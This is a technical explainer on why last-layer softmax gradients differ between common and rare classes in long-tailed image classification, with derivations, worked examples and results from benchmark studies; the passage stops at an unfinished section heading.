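# Why the last linear layer's gradients differ between common and rare classes, and what this implies for rebalancing

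## Long-tailed data and the last linear layer of a classifier

In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes have many labelled examples and many classes have few. Collections of wildlife photographs are long-tailed because people see some species far more often than others, and many collections of medical images and everyday objects are too. A neural network trained in the standard way to classify such data usually recognises the common classes well and the rare ones badly. One explanation is based on the gradients, which determine how each training step changes the network's weights, and in particular on those in the last linear layer, where each class has its own weight vector.

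Collecting more data does not remove the tail. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) observed in *LVIS*, a dataset of everyday objects, that annotating more images mostly adds new rare categories.

Write K for the number of classes, n_k for the number of training examples in class k, and N for the total. A head class is a class with many training examples and a tail class is one with few; where the line falls depends on the dataset. The usual measure of unevenness is the imbalance ratio:

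imbalance ratio = (size of the largest class) / (size of the smallest class)

*Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Yuan, 2026) reports that the imbalance ratios of real datasets often range from 10 to more than 1,000.

A dataset with a high imbalance ratio can still have many examples of its rare classes. If one bank transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, a bank with 100 million transactions has 100,000 examples of fraud. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2021), distinguishes long-tailed problems from ordinary class imbalance by their large number of classes and by how few examples a tail class may have, sometimes only a handful. A tail class is therefore at a disadvantage both because it has fewer examples than other classes and because it has few examples in total. The gradient explanation mainly concerns the first disadvantage.

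### From an image to a loss

An image classifier of the usual kind has two parts. The backbone, which is much the larger, turns an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector h. In many experiments on long-tailed data the backbone is a ResNet, a type of convolutional network whose name carries its number of layers (ResNet-32, ResNet-50). The last linear layer then turns h into one score per class. For each class k it holds a weight vector w_k and a single number b_k, the bias, and the score is

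z_k = w_k · h + b_k

This score is the logit of class k. It is high when h points in roughly the same direction as w_k. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. In a ResNet-50, h has 2,048 entries, so a classifier for 1,000 classes has about two million weights in its last linear layer. Each class has 2,048 of these weights, whether it has a thousand training images or five.

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

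p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so raising one class's probability for an image lowers the probability of at least one other class.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, measures how far these probabilities are from the right answer. Let y_k be 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The loss on one example is

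ℓ = −Σ_k y_k log p_k

which is just minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. In the example above the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. Training aims to minimise L, the average of ℓ over all N training examples.

Class sizes enter through that average. If L_k is the average loss within class k, then

L = Σ_k (n_k / N) L_k

so each class counts in proportion to its size. Yuan works this out for a version of the CIFAR-100-LT benchmark with 10,847 images, where the largest class has 500 images and the smallest has 5. The largest class has a weight of about 4.6% in the loss and the smallest about 0.046%.

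Gradient descent lowers L by many small steps. The gradient ∂L/∂w_k is the vector of derivatives of L with respect to the entries of w_k, and it points in the direction in which L rises fastest. Each step moves the weights the opposite way:

w_k ← w_k − η ∂L/∂w_k

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. The biases and the backbone's weights follow the same rule. Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every step would be slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random sample called a mini-batch. In Yuan's example, a mini-batch of 128 images contains on average 5.9 images of the largest class and 0.059 of the smallest. About 94% of mini-batches contain no image of the smallest class.

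### Measuring success when classes differ in size

Ordinary accuracy, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly, can hide a complete failure on rare classes if those classes are also rare in the test set. Researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, which De Alvis and Seneviratne (2024), in *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements*, define as the mean of the per-class accuracies:

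balanced accuracy = (1/K) Σ_k (correctly classified test examples of class k) / (all test examples of class k)

The fraction inside the sum is the recall of class k. Ordinary and balanced accuracy can differ greatly. In *SciLT*, Chen and Su (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with plain cross-entropy on NIH-Chest, a long-tailed set of chest X-rays, and kept the natural class frequencies in the test set. The model's ordinary accuracy was 41.0%, and its balanced accuracy was 13.6%.

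### The benchmarks

Five datasets recur in research on this problem. The sizes below come from Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*.

| Dataset | Classes | Training examples | Smallest and largest class | Imbalance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT (mild version) | 100 | 19,573 | 50 and 500 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100-LT (middle version) | 100 | 12,608 | 10 and 500 | 50 |
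| CIFAR-100-LT (severe version) | 100 | 10,847 | 5 and 500 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 5 and 1,280 | 256 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 5 and 4,980 | 996 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 2 and 1,000 | 500 |
| LVIS (cropped objects) | 1,203 | 1,269,748 | 1 and 50,550 | 50,550 |

CIFAR-100-LT is artificial. Researchers make it by discarding images from CIFAR-100, a balanced set of 50,000 very small pictures, so that class sizes fall exponentially. Zhu and colleagues follow the version in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019), which in turn cites a paper by Cui and colleagues from the same year for this kind of imbalance. With the classes in order of size and an imbalance ratio of ρ, the formula is

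n_k = n_1 · μ^(k−1), where μ = ρ^(−1/(K−1))

For K = 100 and ρ = 100, μ is about 0.955, so each class is some 4.5% smaller than the one before it.

ImageNet-LT (objects) and Places-LT (scenes) are also subsets of larger datasets. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, sampled both to follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavily skewed quantities. They also introduced a grouping of classes by number of training images, which most later papers follow. In results on these datasets, "head" normally means more than 100 images, "medium" 20 to 100, and "tail" fewer than 20. (Liu and colleagues gave Places-LT 184,500 images, but later papers count 62,500.) *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020) counts 1,643 images in the 136 tail classes of ImageNet-LT, or 1.4% of the total, and 77% of the images in the 391 head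 classes.

The other two datasets have a natural tail. iNaturalist 2018 consists of species photographs that volunteers uploaded to a website. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (2017) introduced its predecessor and argued that the real world is imbalanced and that vision models should be able to cope with this. LVIS is a dataset for detecting objects and tracing their outlines, and its categories are rare (1 to 10 training images), common (11 to 100) or frequent (more than 100). *MosaicFusion* (2023) lists 337 rare, 461 common and 405 frequent categories in the current version. The ratio for LVIS in the table is so large because it counts objects instead of images. Zhu and colleagues cut every labelled object out of its picture to make a classification task, and one picture can contain dozens of objects of a frequent class.

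### How badly plain training does

Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT with ordinary softmax and cross-entropy for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). Its recall on test images was 66.0% for head classes, 38.1% for medium classes and 8.8% for tail classes. Ordinary and balanced accuracy are both 44.9%, because the test set has 50 images of every class.

The network also misclassified most of the tail-class images it had trained on, and its recall on those classes was nearly half as high on test images as on training images. Having only five or ten images of a class could easily explain why a network fails on new images of it, but it is less obvious that this explains why it fails on the images it trained on. This is a reason to look at the training process itself.

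The imbalance ratio is a poor predictor of the accuracy gap between head and tail classes. The ratio for iNaturalist 2018 is about twice that of ImageNet-LT, yet the same kind of network reached 75.3% accuracy on its head classes and 60.0% on its tail classes, a far smaller gap than on ImageNet-LT. On the LVIS crops, accuracy was 45.5% on head classes and 0.3% on tail classes. The ratio depends only on the largest and smallest classes, and the distribution of the other class sizes probably matters too. Head classes make up about a tenth of all classes in iNaturalist 2018 and more than a third in ImageNet-LT.

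Instead of training a ResNet-50 from random weights, researchers now often fine-tune a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data, on the long-tailed dataset. In the comparison by Chen and Su, the best fine-tuned models reach about 77% on ImageNet-LT, against 47% to 61% for specialised methods that train from scratch, and tail classes gain the most. On iNaturalist 2018 the improvement is only a few points. The choice of loss still matters even with better features. When Chen and Su fine-tuned a foundation model on ISIC, a set of skin images, plain cross-entropy gave a balanced accuracy of 62.2%, and a loss that corrects for class frequency gave 72.4%.

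### Where the gradient explanation comes from

In *An Improved Algorithm for Neural Network Classification of Imbalanced Training Sets*, Anand, Mehrotra and colleagues (1991) studied two-class problems using small networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error instead of cross-entropy. They split the gradient into a part from each class and showed that, with random initial weights, the expected length of each part is roughly proportional to the size of the class. They also showed that the two parts point more than 90 degrees apart at the first step if all inputs are positive. The larger class then dominates the total gradient, and a step that lowers its error raises the smaller class's error. Nearly all of this initial change occurs in the output layer, because the error signals shrink as they pass back through the network.

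In one test by Anand and colleagues (journal version, 1993), with 25 examples in one class and 600 in the other, ordinary training needed between 19,532 and 43,755 iterations to reduce errors to an acceptable level. A modified rule, which moved the weights along the line halfway between the two classes' preferred directions, needed fewer than 900. Ordinary training did eventually reach that level, so the result explains a delay, and it concerns errors on the training set. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) cites evidence of a similar delay in deep networks, where stochastic gradient descent learns minority classes later than majority ones.

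In a softmax over many classes, every example of one class is also a counterexample for all the others, and it changes each class's weight vector by an amount that depends on the residual p_k − y_k. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition*, argued that this holds rare classes back. A rare class seldom receives an update from its own examples, but it constantly receives "discouraging gradients" from the examples of other classes, which lower its probability. They measured the average size of both kinds of gradient in the last layer of an object detector trained on LVIS. The gradients from a class's own examples were larger for frequent classes, while those from everything else were larger for rare classes. The measurement does not isolate the effect of common classes, because a detector also treats patches of background as counterexamples.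 Still, Tan and colleagues won the 2019 LVIS Challenge with a loss that leaves out much of the discouraging gradient on rare classes, and a follow-up, *The Equalization Losses* (2022), named imbalanced gradients as the main cause of poor tail accuracy.

That diagnosis leaves open which gradients differ between head and tail classes, why they differ, and whether they should be equalised. The unequal gradients are the correct gradients of L, in which a class with 100 times as many examples has 100 times the weight. If future data will have the same class frequencies as the training data, L may well be the right thing to minimise. Balanced accuracy is a different goal, and equalising the gradients does not reliably improve it. When Yuan trained a ResNet-32 on the severe version of CIFAR-100-LT with mini-batches that drew every class equally often, accuracy fell for head, medium and tail classes.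 Yuan attributes the fall to overfitting, because the network saw the same few tail images repeatedly.

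## The gradient that a single example sends to each class

With softmax and cross-entropy, a single training example gives the weight vector w_k of class k a gradient equal to the feature vector h multiplied by the residual p_k − y_k. The feature vector is the same for every class, so only the residual makes the gradients differ between classes.

### Deriving the gradient

Take one example and write p_y for the probability of its true class. Its loss is −log p_y. Substituting the softmax formula for p_y gives

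ℓ = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y

Now differentiate with respect to the logit z_k. The derivative of the first term is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is just p_k. The derivative of the second term is −1 if k is the true class and 0 otherwise, which is −y_k. Hence

∂ℓ/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

The weight vector w_k appears only in the logit z_k = w_k · h + b_k, and the derivative of that logit with respect to w_k is h. By the chain rule,

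∂ℓ/∂w_k = (p_k − y_k) h

The gradient on the bias b_k is the residual alone. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, the two kinds of class get these updates:

true class: w_y ← w_y + η (1 − p_y) h

wrong class: w_k ← w_k − η p_k h

The example pulls its own class's vector towards its features and pushes every other class's vector away from them.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, works with an image whose logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The residuals depend on which class is the true one:

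| True class | Cat residual | Chicken residual | Dog residual | Sum of absolute residuals | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.21 | −0.31 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Cat | −0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 1.57 |
| Dog | 0.21 | 0.69 | −0.90 | 1.79 | 2.27 |

Suppose the image shows a chicken and its feature vector is h = (2, 1). The gradients are about (0.42, 0.21) for cat, (−0.62, −0.31) for chicken and (0.21, 0.10) for dog. With a learning rate of 0.1 and fixed biases, one step raises the chicken logit by 0.16 and lowers the cat logit by 0.10 and the dog logit by 0.05. The probability of chicken rises from 0.69 to 0.74.

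The residuals in each row of the table sum to zero because the probabilities and the labels each sum to one. The pull on the true class therefore equals in size the total push on the wrong classes, and a step leaves the sum of all the weight vectors unchanged.

A push subtracts a small multiple of h from w_k. This always lowers the class's logit for that example, but it shortens w_k only if w_k · h is positive. A tail class also gets pulls from its own examples. The formula therefore does not support the claim in *Feature-Balanced Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2023) that tail classes always receive "punishment signals" and that their weight vectors always shrink as a result.

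### Does a higher probability mean a larger gradient?

Researchers sometimes state that a class's gradient grows with its softmax probability. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) did so in *Accelerated Training for Massive Classification via Dynamic Class Selection*, which aimed to reduce the computation needed to train face recognition systems. Their dataset had about 87,000 classes, one per person. After 23 epochs, the 1,000 highest-scoring classes for an image held over 95% of the probability on average, and the gradient was similarly concentrated. They concluded that each training step could skip most of the classes.

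The gradient for a wrong class k has size p_k times the length of h, so it grows with the class's probability. For the true class y, the size is (1 − p_y) times the length of h, which shrinks as the probability rises. In the last row of the table above, the true class, dog, has the lowest probability of the three classes and the largest gradient.

No wrong class can have a larger gradient than the true class on the same example, because 1 − p_y is the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) describes the true class's gradient as much larger than the others. That holds when the probability assigned to wrong classes is spread over many of them. If one wrong class has most of it, that class's gradient is nearly as large as the true class's.

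The exception matters more for long-tailed data than for face recognition, where a partly trained network usually ranks the true class near the top. When a network gives a tail class a low probability on almost every image, including images of that class, each of the class's own examples pulls almost as strongly as its feature vector allows, while each example of another class pushes only weakly. If the tail class gets too little pull overall, it is because the class has few examples, not because each example has a weak effect.

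### Difficulty multiplied by feature size

The per-example gradient size combines the gradients that one example sends to all the classes. Park, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Influence-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Visual Classification*, add up the absolute values of all its entries, which gives a product of two sums:

Σ_k |p_k − y_k| × Σ_l |h_l|

The residual part simplifies further. The true class contributes 1 − p_y, and the wrong classes together contribute the same amount again, so

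Σ_k |p_k − y_k| = 2(1 − p_y)

The per-example gradient size is thus 2(1 − p_y)‖h‖₁, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. The factor 2(1 − p_y) measures how hard the example currently is, from 0 for a fully confident correct prediction to 2 for a fully confident mistake. This factor doesn't depend on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. The Euclidean length of the gradient does depend on that division, but for a given p_y and h it varies by a factor of at most √2.

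The two factors are linked because longer feature vectors also spread the logits further apart. Doubling h in the example above, with all biases at zero, changes the logits to 2.0, 4.4 and 0.6. If the image shows a chicken, the prediction is correct, p_y rises from 0.69 to 0.90, and the gradient shrinks by about a third despite the larger features. If the image shows a dog, the prediction is wrong and the gradient more than doubles.

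Many methods for long-tailed data change the loss in a way that depends only on p_y and the class label. Jagati, Tembhurne and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long-Tailed Learning*, show what this does to the gradient for their own method, which multiplies cross-entropy by a weight that depends on the example's class and on p_y. The gradient on the logits is still the vector of residuals, multiplied by a single number. The same argument works for any smooth function f(p_y), because the derivative of p_y with respect to z_k is p_y(y_k − p_k), so that

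∂f(p_y)/∂z_k = −f′(p_y) p_y (p_k − y_k)

A loss that only changes how much each example counts scales the gradients that an example sends to all the wrong classes by the same factor. Reducing the gradient to one wrong class while leaving the gradient to another unchanged requires a loss that treats the wrong classes differently.

### Saturation

An example's gradient shrinks quickly as the example becomes easy. With two classes, 1 − p_y = 1/(1 + exp(d)), where d is the true class's logit minus the other class's. This equals 0.5 at d = 0, about 0.12 at d = 2, 0.007 at d = 5 and 0.00005 at d = 10. Researchers call this softmax saturation. A saturated example still counts in the average loss, but it contributes almost nothing to the update. If later updates lower p_y, the gradient grows again.

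Saturation can happen early in training. *Noisy Softmax* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2017) reports that when a network was trained on the balanced CIFAR-100 dataset, the average probability of the true class on training images rose quickly to almost 0.9. The average of 2(1 − p_y) was then about 0.2, compared with 1.98 for a network that gives all 100 classes equal probability.

It is less clear whether early saturation does any harm. Chen and his co-authors argue that it stops training from exploring better solutions. To delay it, they subtracted random positive noise from the true class's logit during training, and the test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 31.8% to 28.5%. Noise with the opposite sign, which speeds up saturation, raised the error to nearly 37%. Noise that was equally likely to raise or lower the logit made little difference, so the benefit did not come from randomness alone. But subtracting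 from the true logit also forces the network to separate the classes by a wider margin, so the improvement may be due to that margin, delayed saturation, or both.

Saturation may even be useful for long-tailed data. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (Li, Cheung and Lu) adds no noise to the logit of the largest class and progressively more to those of smaller classes. This is meant to let head-class examples saturate and drop out of training while tail-class examples stay active.

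### Three quantities called "gradient magnitude"

Per-example gradient size is one of several things that researchers mean by the magnitude of a gradient. Others measure the class-row gradient, which averages over all examples but covers only one class's weight vector. Still others split that average into pull and push. Writing p_ik for the probability that example i gives to class k, y_ik for its label and h_i for its features, the definitions are:

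| Quantity | Formula | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| Per-example gradient size | 2(1 − p_y)‖h‖₁ | One example, all classes |
| Class-row gradient | (1/N) Σ_i (p_ik − y_ik) h_i | All examples, one class |
| Pull on class k | (1/N) Σ (1 − p_ik) h_i over examples of class k | The class's own examples |
| Push on class k | (1/N) Σ p_ik h_i over all other examples | Other classes' examples |

The class-row gradient is the push minus the pull. It can be close to zero while both parts are large, because they can cancel.

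Papers also use different names for the two parts. Zhu and colleagues call them reward and penalty, while *Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning* (2022) calls them attraction and repulsion. *The Equalization Losses* calls them positive and negative gradients and measures them by summing absolute residuals, which ignores the features and any cancellation between gradients.

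A hypothetical two-class example shows how much the choice of quantity matters. Suppose that partway through training, a head class has 1,000 examples with p_y = 0.95 each, and a tail class has 10 examples with p_y = 0.2 each. Every feature vector has norm 1, and we measure pull and push by total absolute residuals.

| | Head class | Tail class |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one example's gradient | 0.1 | 1.6 |
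| Total pull | 50 | 8 |
| Total push | 8 | 50 |
| Length of class-row gradient | Equal for both | Equal for both |

The class-row gradients have equal length because, with only two classes, every example's two residuals are equal and opposite. Depending on which quantity they measured, researchers using the same network and data could correctly report that tail gradients are 16 times larger than head gradients, about six times smaller, or no different.

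Published findings conflict in much the same way. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) reports earlier work in which data from underrepresented groups produced larger gradients. Those gradients were for individual examples and covered the whole network instead of just the last layer. Their size matters in differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person's data by capping the size of each example's gradient and then adding noise. When Xu and colleagues trained this way on handwritten digits with one digit made rare, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on the common digits and by 68 on the rare one. The cap probably explains part of that gap, though the added noise also hurts small groups more.

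*The Equalization Losses*, by contrast, finds that both the pull and push gradients, accumulated over training, were smaller for tail classes on several long-tailed datasets. The push was small, unlike in the two-class case above, because the network rarely gave a tail class much probability on other classes' images. The ratio of pull to push was close to 0 for tail classes and close to 1 for head classes.

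Park and colleagues also found smaller gradients for a tail class, and they measured them for individual examples. They trained a ResNet-32 on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 planes and 50 trucks. But they compared all 50 trucks with only the 50 planes that had the largest gradients, the top 1% of that class. The hardest planes therefore had larger gradients than the trucks, but this is little evidence about a typical plane.

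The difference between head and tail classes also depends on when in training it is measured. If a network starts by assigning every class probability 1/K, every example has the same residual factor, 2(1 − 1/K). Differences appear once the network has learned many of the head-class examples but few of the tail-class ones, and they can disappear if it eventually fits the whole training set.

### One sigmoid per class

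Some classifiers, including many object detectors, replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. The probability of class k is then the sigmoid of its own logit, p_k = 1/(1 + exp(−z_k)). The loss is the sum of −log p_k for the true class and −log(1 − p_k) for every other class. Its derivative with respect to z_k is p_k − 1 if k is the true class and p_k otherwise, so the gradient on w_k is again (p_k − y_k)h.

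The formula has the same form, but the probabilities no longer have to sum to one. For the chicken image, the logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 give probabilities of 0.73, 0.90 and 0.57, so the residuals are 0.73 for cat, −0.10 for chicken and 0.57 for dog. The total push is 1.31 and the pull is 0.10, whereas both were 0.31 under softmax. The identity Σ_k |p_k − y_k| = 2(1 − p_y) therefore no longer holds, and an example can be saturated for its own class while still sending large gradients to other classes.

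With sigmoid outputs and many classes, the total push can be far larger than the pull. If all logits start at zero, each sigmoid gives 0.5. In a problem with 1,000 classes, one example then produces a pull of 0.5 on its own class and a total push of 499.5 on the other 999, measured in absolute residuals. Under softmax, the pull and the total push would both be 0.999.

Under softmax, raising the correct class's logit lowers the probability of every other class, which shrinks the residuals that push the wrong classes' logits down. With sigmoids, changing one logit doesn't affect the other classes' residuals. *On the Learning Property of Logistic and Softmax Losses for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an advantage and a drawback of this independence. Each class can be modelled separately, but its sigmoid treats all the other classes as one negative class. If only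 one of those classes resembles the target class, its hard examples may have little influence among the many easy ones, and the network may keep confusing the two classes.

The independence of sigmoid outputs also makes their gradients easier to rebalance. *The Equalization Losses* can increase the gradient from a class's positive examples and reduce the gradient from its negative examples without directly changing the residuals of any other class. For softmax, it adjusts the logits instead, on the grounds that a task with a single correct answer depends on how the classes rank.

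## How class sizes change the summed gradient during training

In each training step, a class's weight vector moves by the sum of many small pulls and pushes, one from each training example. Larger classes contribute more terms to this sum. To see their effect, write π_j = n_j / N for the share of the training set that belongs to class j, and group the examples by class. The class-row gradient is then

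∂L/∂w_k = −π_k a_k + Σ_{j≠k} π_j r_jk

Here a_k is the average of (1 − p_ik) h_i over the examples of class k, and r_jk is the average of p_ik h_i over the examples of class j. The first term is the pull on class k, and the sum is the push, with one term from each other class. The shares π stay fixed during training, but the averages change with the network's predictions, so the effect of class size changes too.

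Consider a dataset with 900 head examples, 90 middle examples and 10 tail examples.

### Before the network has learned anything

Zhu and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified starting point. Suppose the network gives every class probability 1/K on every example, and every entry of every feature vector equals the same positive constant v. Class k then gets a pull of size 1 − 1/K from each of its n_k examples and a push of size 1/K from each of the other N − n_k. With a learning rate of 1, the net change in each entry of w_k is

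v (n_k/N − 1/K)

which is proportional to K·n_k − N. For v = 1, this gives +0.567 for the head class, −0.243 for the middle class and −0.323 for the tail class.

The signed update increases linearly with class size, but its magnitude does not, since the tail class gets a larger update than the middle class, but in the wrong direction. The direction depends on whether a class is larger or smaller than the average class, which here has 333 examples. In the severe version of CIFAR-100-LT, the average class has about 108 images, so the theorem gives the 33 largest classes a net pull and the other 67 a net push. The largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, but its update is only about four times as large in magnitude.

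With identical features, no classifier could tell the classes apart, and training could only teach the network how common each class is. The theorem is more realistic for the biases, because their gradients contain no features. If all probabilities start at 1/K, the first update changes each bias b_k by exactly n_k/N − 1/K (times the learning rate), whatever the images look like.

### When the classes look different

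Now take the opposite extreme. All images of a class share one feature vector of length 1, and the vectors of different classes are perpendicular. The probabilities are still uniform. With a learning rate of 1, the three weight vectors change as follows, where a plus sign means towards the images in question and a minus sign means away from them:

| Weight vector | Along head features | Along middle features | Along tail features | Length of update |
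|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | +0.600 | −0.030 | −0.003 | 0.601 |
| Middle | −0.300 | +0.060 | −0.003 | 0.306 |
| Tail | −0.300 | −0.030 | +0.007 | 0.302 |

The head vector's update is only twice as long as the tail vector's, but the two differ more in direction. Nearly all of the head vector's update points towards head images. Only 0.007 of the tail vector's update points towards tail images, and most of the rest points away from head images.

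This push is useful on head images, where the tail logit should be low. It does no harm on tail images if the features of different classes are perpendicular, but it can if they overlap. Suppose the feature vectors of any two classes have a cosine similarity of c. One step with learning rate η then changes the tail logit on tail images by η(0.0067 − 0.33c), so the logit falls if c is above about 0.02. A standard ResNet's features are never negative, so their cosines are positive and can easily exceed 0.02. The bias acts like a feature that all images share, so even with perpendicular feature vectors, its change of −0.323 outweighs the gain of 0.007 from the weights.

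The first steps can therefore make a rare class worse. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* derives a condition for this with two classes, using the gradients that each class's own examples send to the whole network. Let α be the angle between the two gradients, and let C be the length of the other class's gradient divided by the length of the class's own. A small step of gradient descent lowers the class's loss only if

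cos α > −1/C

Early in training, C for the smaller class is proportional to the imbalance ratio. If C is 60, the two gradients may point at most 91 degrees apart. In an experiment where the larger class had 60 times as many examples, its recall reached 1 within the first epoch, while the smaller class's recall stayed at zero for a time. Rescaling the two gradients to equal length removed this initial failure when each step used the full training set, which is good evidence that the difference in length caused it. With mini-batches, the same rescaling was enough only when the batches were large, because the few rare examples in a batch give a noisy estimate of the right direction.

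### When predictions match the class frequencies

Biases and shared features can adjust quickly, since they don't have to distinguish the classes. Suppose they have adjusted so that the network gives each class a probability equal to its frequency, π_k, on every image. In the example, the network then predicts "head" every time, with 90% accuracy and 33% balanced accuracy.

Write μ_k for the average feature vector of class k and h̄ for the average over the whole training set. Substituting p_ik = π_k into the class-row gradient gives

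∂L/∂w_k = π_k (h̄ − μ_k)

The length of a class's gradient is the class's frequency times the distance between its mean and the overall mean. This is 0.121 for the head class, 0.115 for the middle class and 0.013 for the tail class. The head and middle classes have nearly equal gradient lengths, even though the head class is ten times the size of the middle class, because the head class dominates the overall mean and so its own mean is close to it.

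The total pull and the total push on class k, measured by absolute residuals per training example, are now both π_k(1 − π_k). Pull and push therefore balance in every class, even though the network misclassifies every middle and tail image, so this balance does not show that a classifier performs equally well on all classes.

The update now points in a useful direction for every class, from the overall mean towards the class's own mean, but the tail class moves slowly. To classify a tail image correctly, the network has to close a gap of log(0.9/0.01) ≈ 4.5 between the head and tail logits. With a learning rate of 1, the first step narrows this gap by about 0.019, and at that rate closing it would take about 240 steps. The middle class, with a smaller gap and a larger gradient, would need about 14.

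### Late in training

Suppose that much later in training the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on head images, 0.9 on middle images and 0.3 on tail images, and splits the rest equally between the two wrong classes. The residual for the true class is 0.01 on a head image and 0.7 on a tail image, which is 70 times as large, but there are 90 times as many head images. The per-example gradient sizes, 2(1 − p_y), sum to 18 for the head class and 14 for the tail class, so saturation has removed most of the head class's advantage.

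The class-row gradients have also become nearly equal in length. The table compares the three points in training, with pull and push again measured by absolute residuals and divided by N:

| | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform probabilities** | | | |
| Pull | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| Push | 0.033 | 0.303 | 0.330 |
| Length of class-row gradient | 0.601 | 0.306 | 0.302 |
| **Probabilities equal to class frequencies** | | | |
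| Pull | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Push | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Length of class-row gradient | 0.121 | 0.115 | 0.013 |
| **Late in training** | | | |
| Pull | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Push | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Length of class-row gradient | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.009 |

The pull on the tail class hardly changes, and it can never exceed 0.01, the class's share of the data, however badly the network does on tail images. The push falls by a factor of more than 30 once the network has learned that the class is rare. The tail class is therefore disadvantaged at first by a strong push, and then for a long time by its weak pull.

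### What researchers have measured

In *Equalization Loss v2*, Tan, Lu and colleagues trained an object detector on the 1,203 categories of LVIS and summed the absolute gradients on the logits over the entire run, keeping separate totals for the pull and the push on each class. The ratio of pull to push was close to 1 for head classes and close to 0 for tail classes, the same pattern that *The Equalization Losses* later reported. Longer training barely changed the ratio, and tripling the number of epochs raised the average precision on rare categories, a detection score out of 100, only from 0 to 2.0.

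Such a total can misrepresent the current balance because it still includes the early pushes. If the network in the example spends 10 steps at uniform probabilities and then 100 steps at the class frequencies, the accumulated ratio for the tail class is about 0.25, even though pull and push were equal during the last 100 steps. The detector also used sigmoids and background patches, unlike an ordinary classifier.

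Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Aware Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Classifier*, found the same pattern with softmax and cross-entropy on CIFAR-100-LT, so it doesn't require sigmoids or background patches. Tail classes had a much lower accumulated ratio of pull to push than head classes. For any given weight vector, most of the push came from head images and very little from tail images. They argue that this causes a second kind of error, where the network confuses tail classes with one another, because almost nothing pushes a tail class's vector away from the images of other tail classes.

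*Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning* measures the push from each class in a network trained on CIFAR-10-LT. It reports the average length of the gradient that each of the other nine classes contributes to the weight vector of the rarest class. With cross-entropy these lengths differed greatly, as the factors π_j in the formula suggest. The paper connects this imbalance with minority collapse, in which the weight vectors of rare classes end up pointing in nearly the same direction. The published curves start at epoch 40, so they don't cover the first steps, where the theorem of Zhu and colleagues applies.

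Zhu and colleagues measured pull and push with the network's weights frozen, instead of adding them up over the course of training. They passed the training set through the network once and computed the difference between pull and push as a percentage of the pull. On long-tailed datasets, this percentage was higher for head classes than for tail classes. On the balanced versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it was similar across the same groups of classes, so the difference comes from the number of images and not from what the images show.

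Other figures in the same paper seem to suggest the opposite. They compare the average probability that a trained network gives each class over the training set with the class's frequency. The difference is the average of p_ik − y_ik, which is the total push minus the total pull on the class's logit, divided by the number of training examples. The average probability of tail classes was 12.9% below their frequency on ImageNet-LT and 71.6% below on the severe version of CIFAR-100-LT. In these trained networks, the pull on tail logits was therefore stronger than the push. For head classes, the push was slightly stronger.

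The two results may differ because the snapshot includes the features and the average probabilities do not. If a feature is active on head images but not on tail images, the tail vector gets a push along that feature and almost no pull. Dividing by such a small pull produces a large negative percentage, even if the total pull on the class is larger than the total push. Whatever the reason for the difference, other classes' examples do not necessarily keep pushing a tail class's logits down on balance until the end of training.

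*Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports how closely the gradient from one class's examples aligns with the gradient of the whole mini-batch. On CIFAR-10-LT with cross-entropy, the two largest classes stayed closely aligned with the batch, while the alignment of the two smallest classes declined after epoch 50. The paper interprets this decline as a sign that tail classes contribute less and less to training. That may be right, but alignment depends on the direction of the gradients as well as their size. Two class gradients of equal size that point in nearly opposite directions would also align poorly with their sum.

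### Class size and confidence

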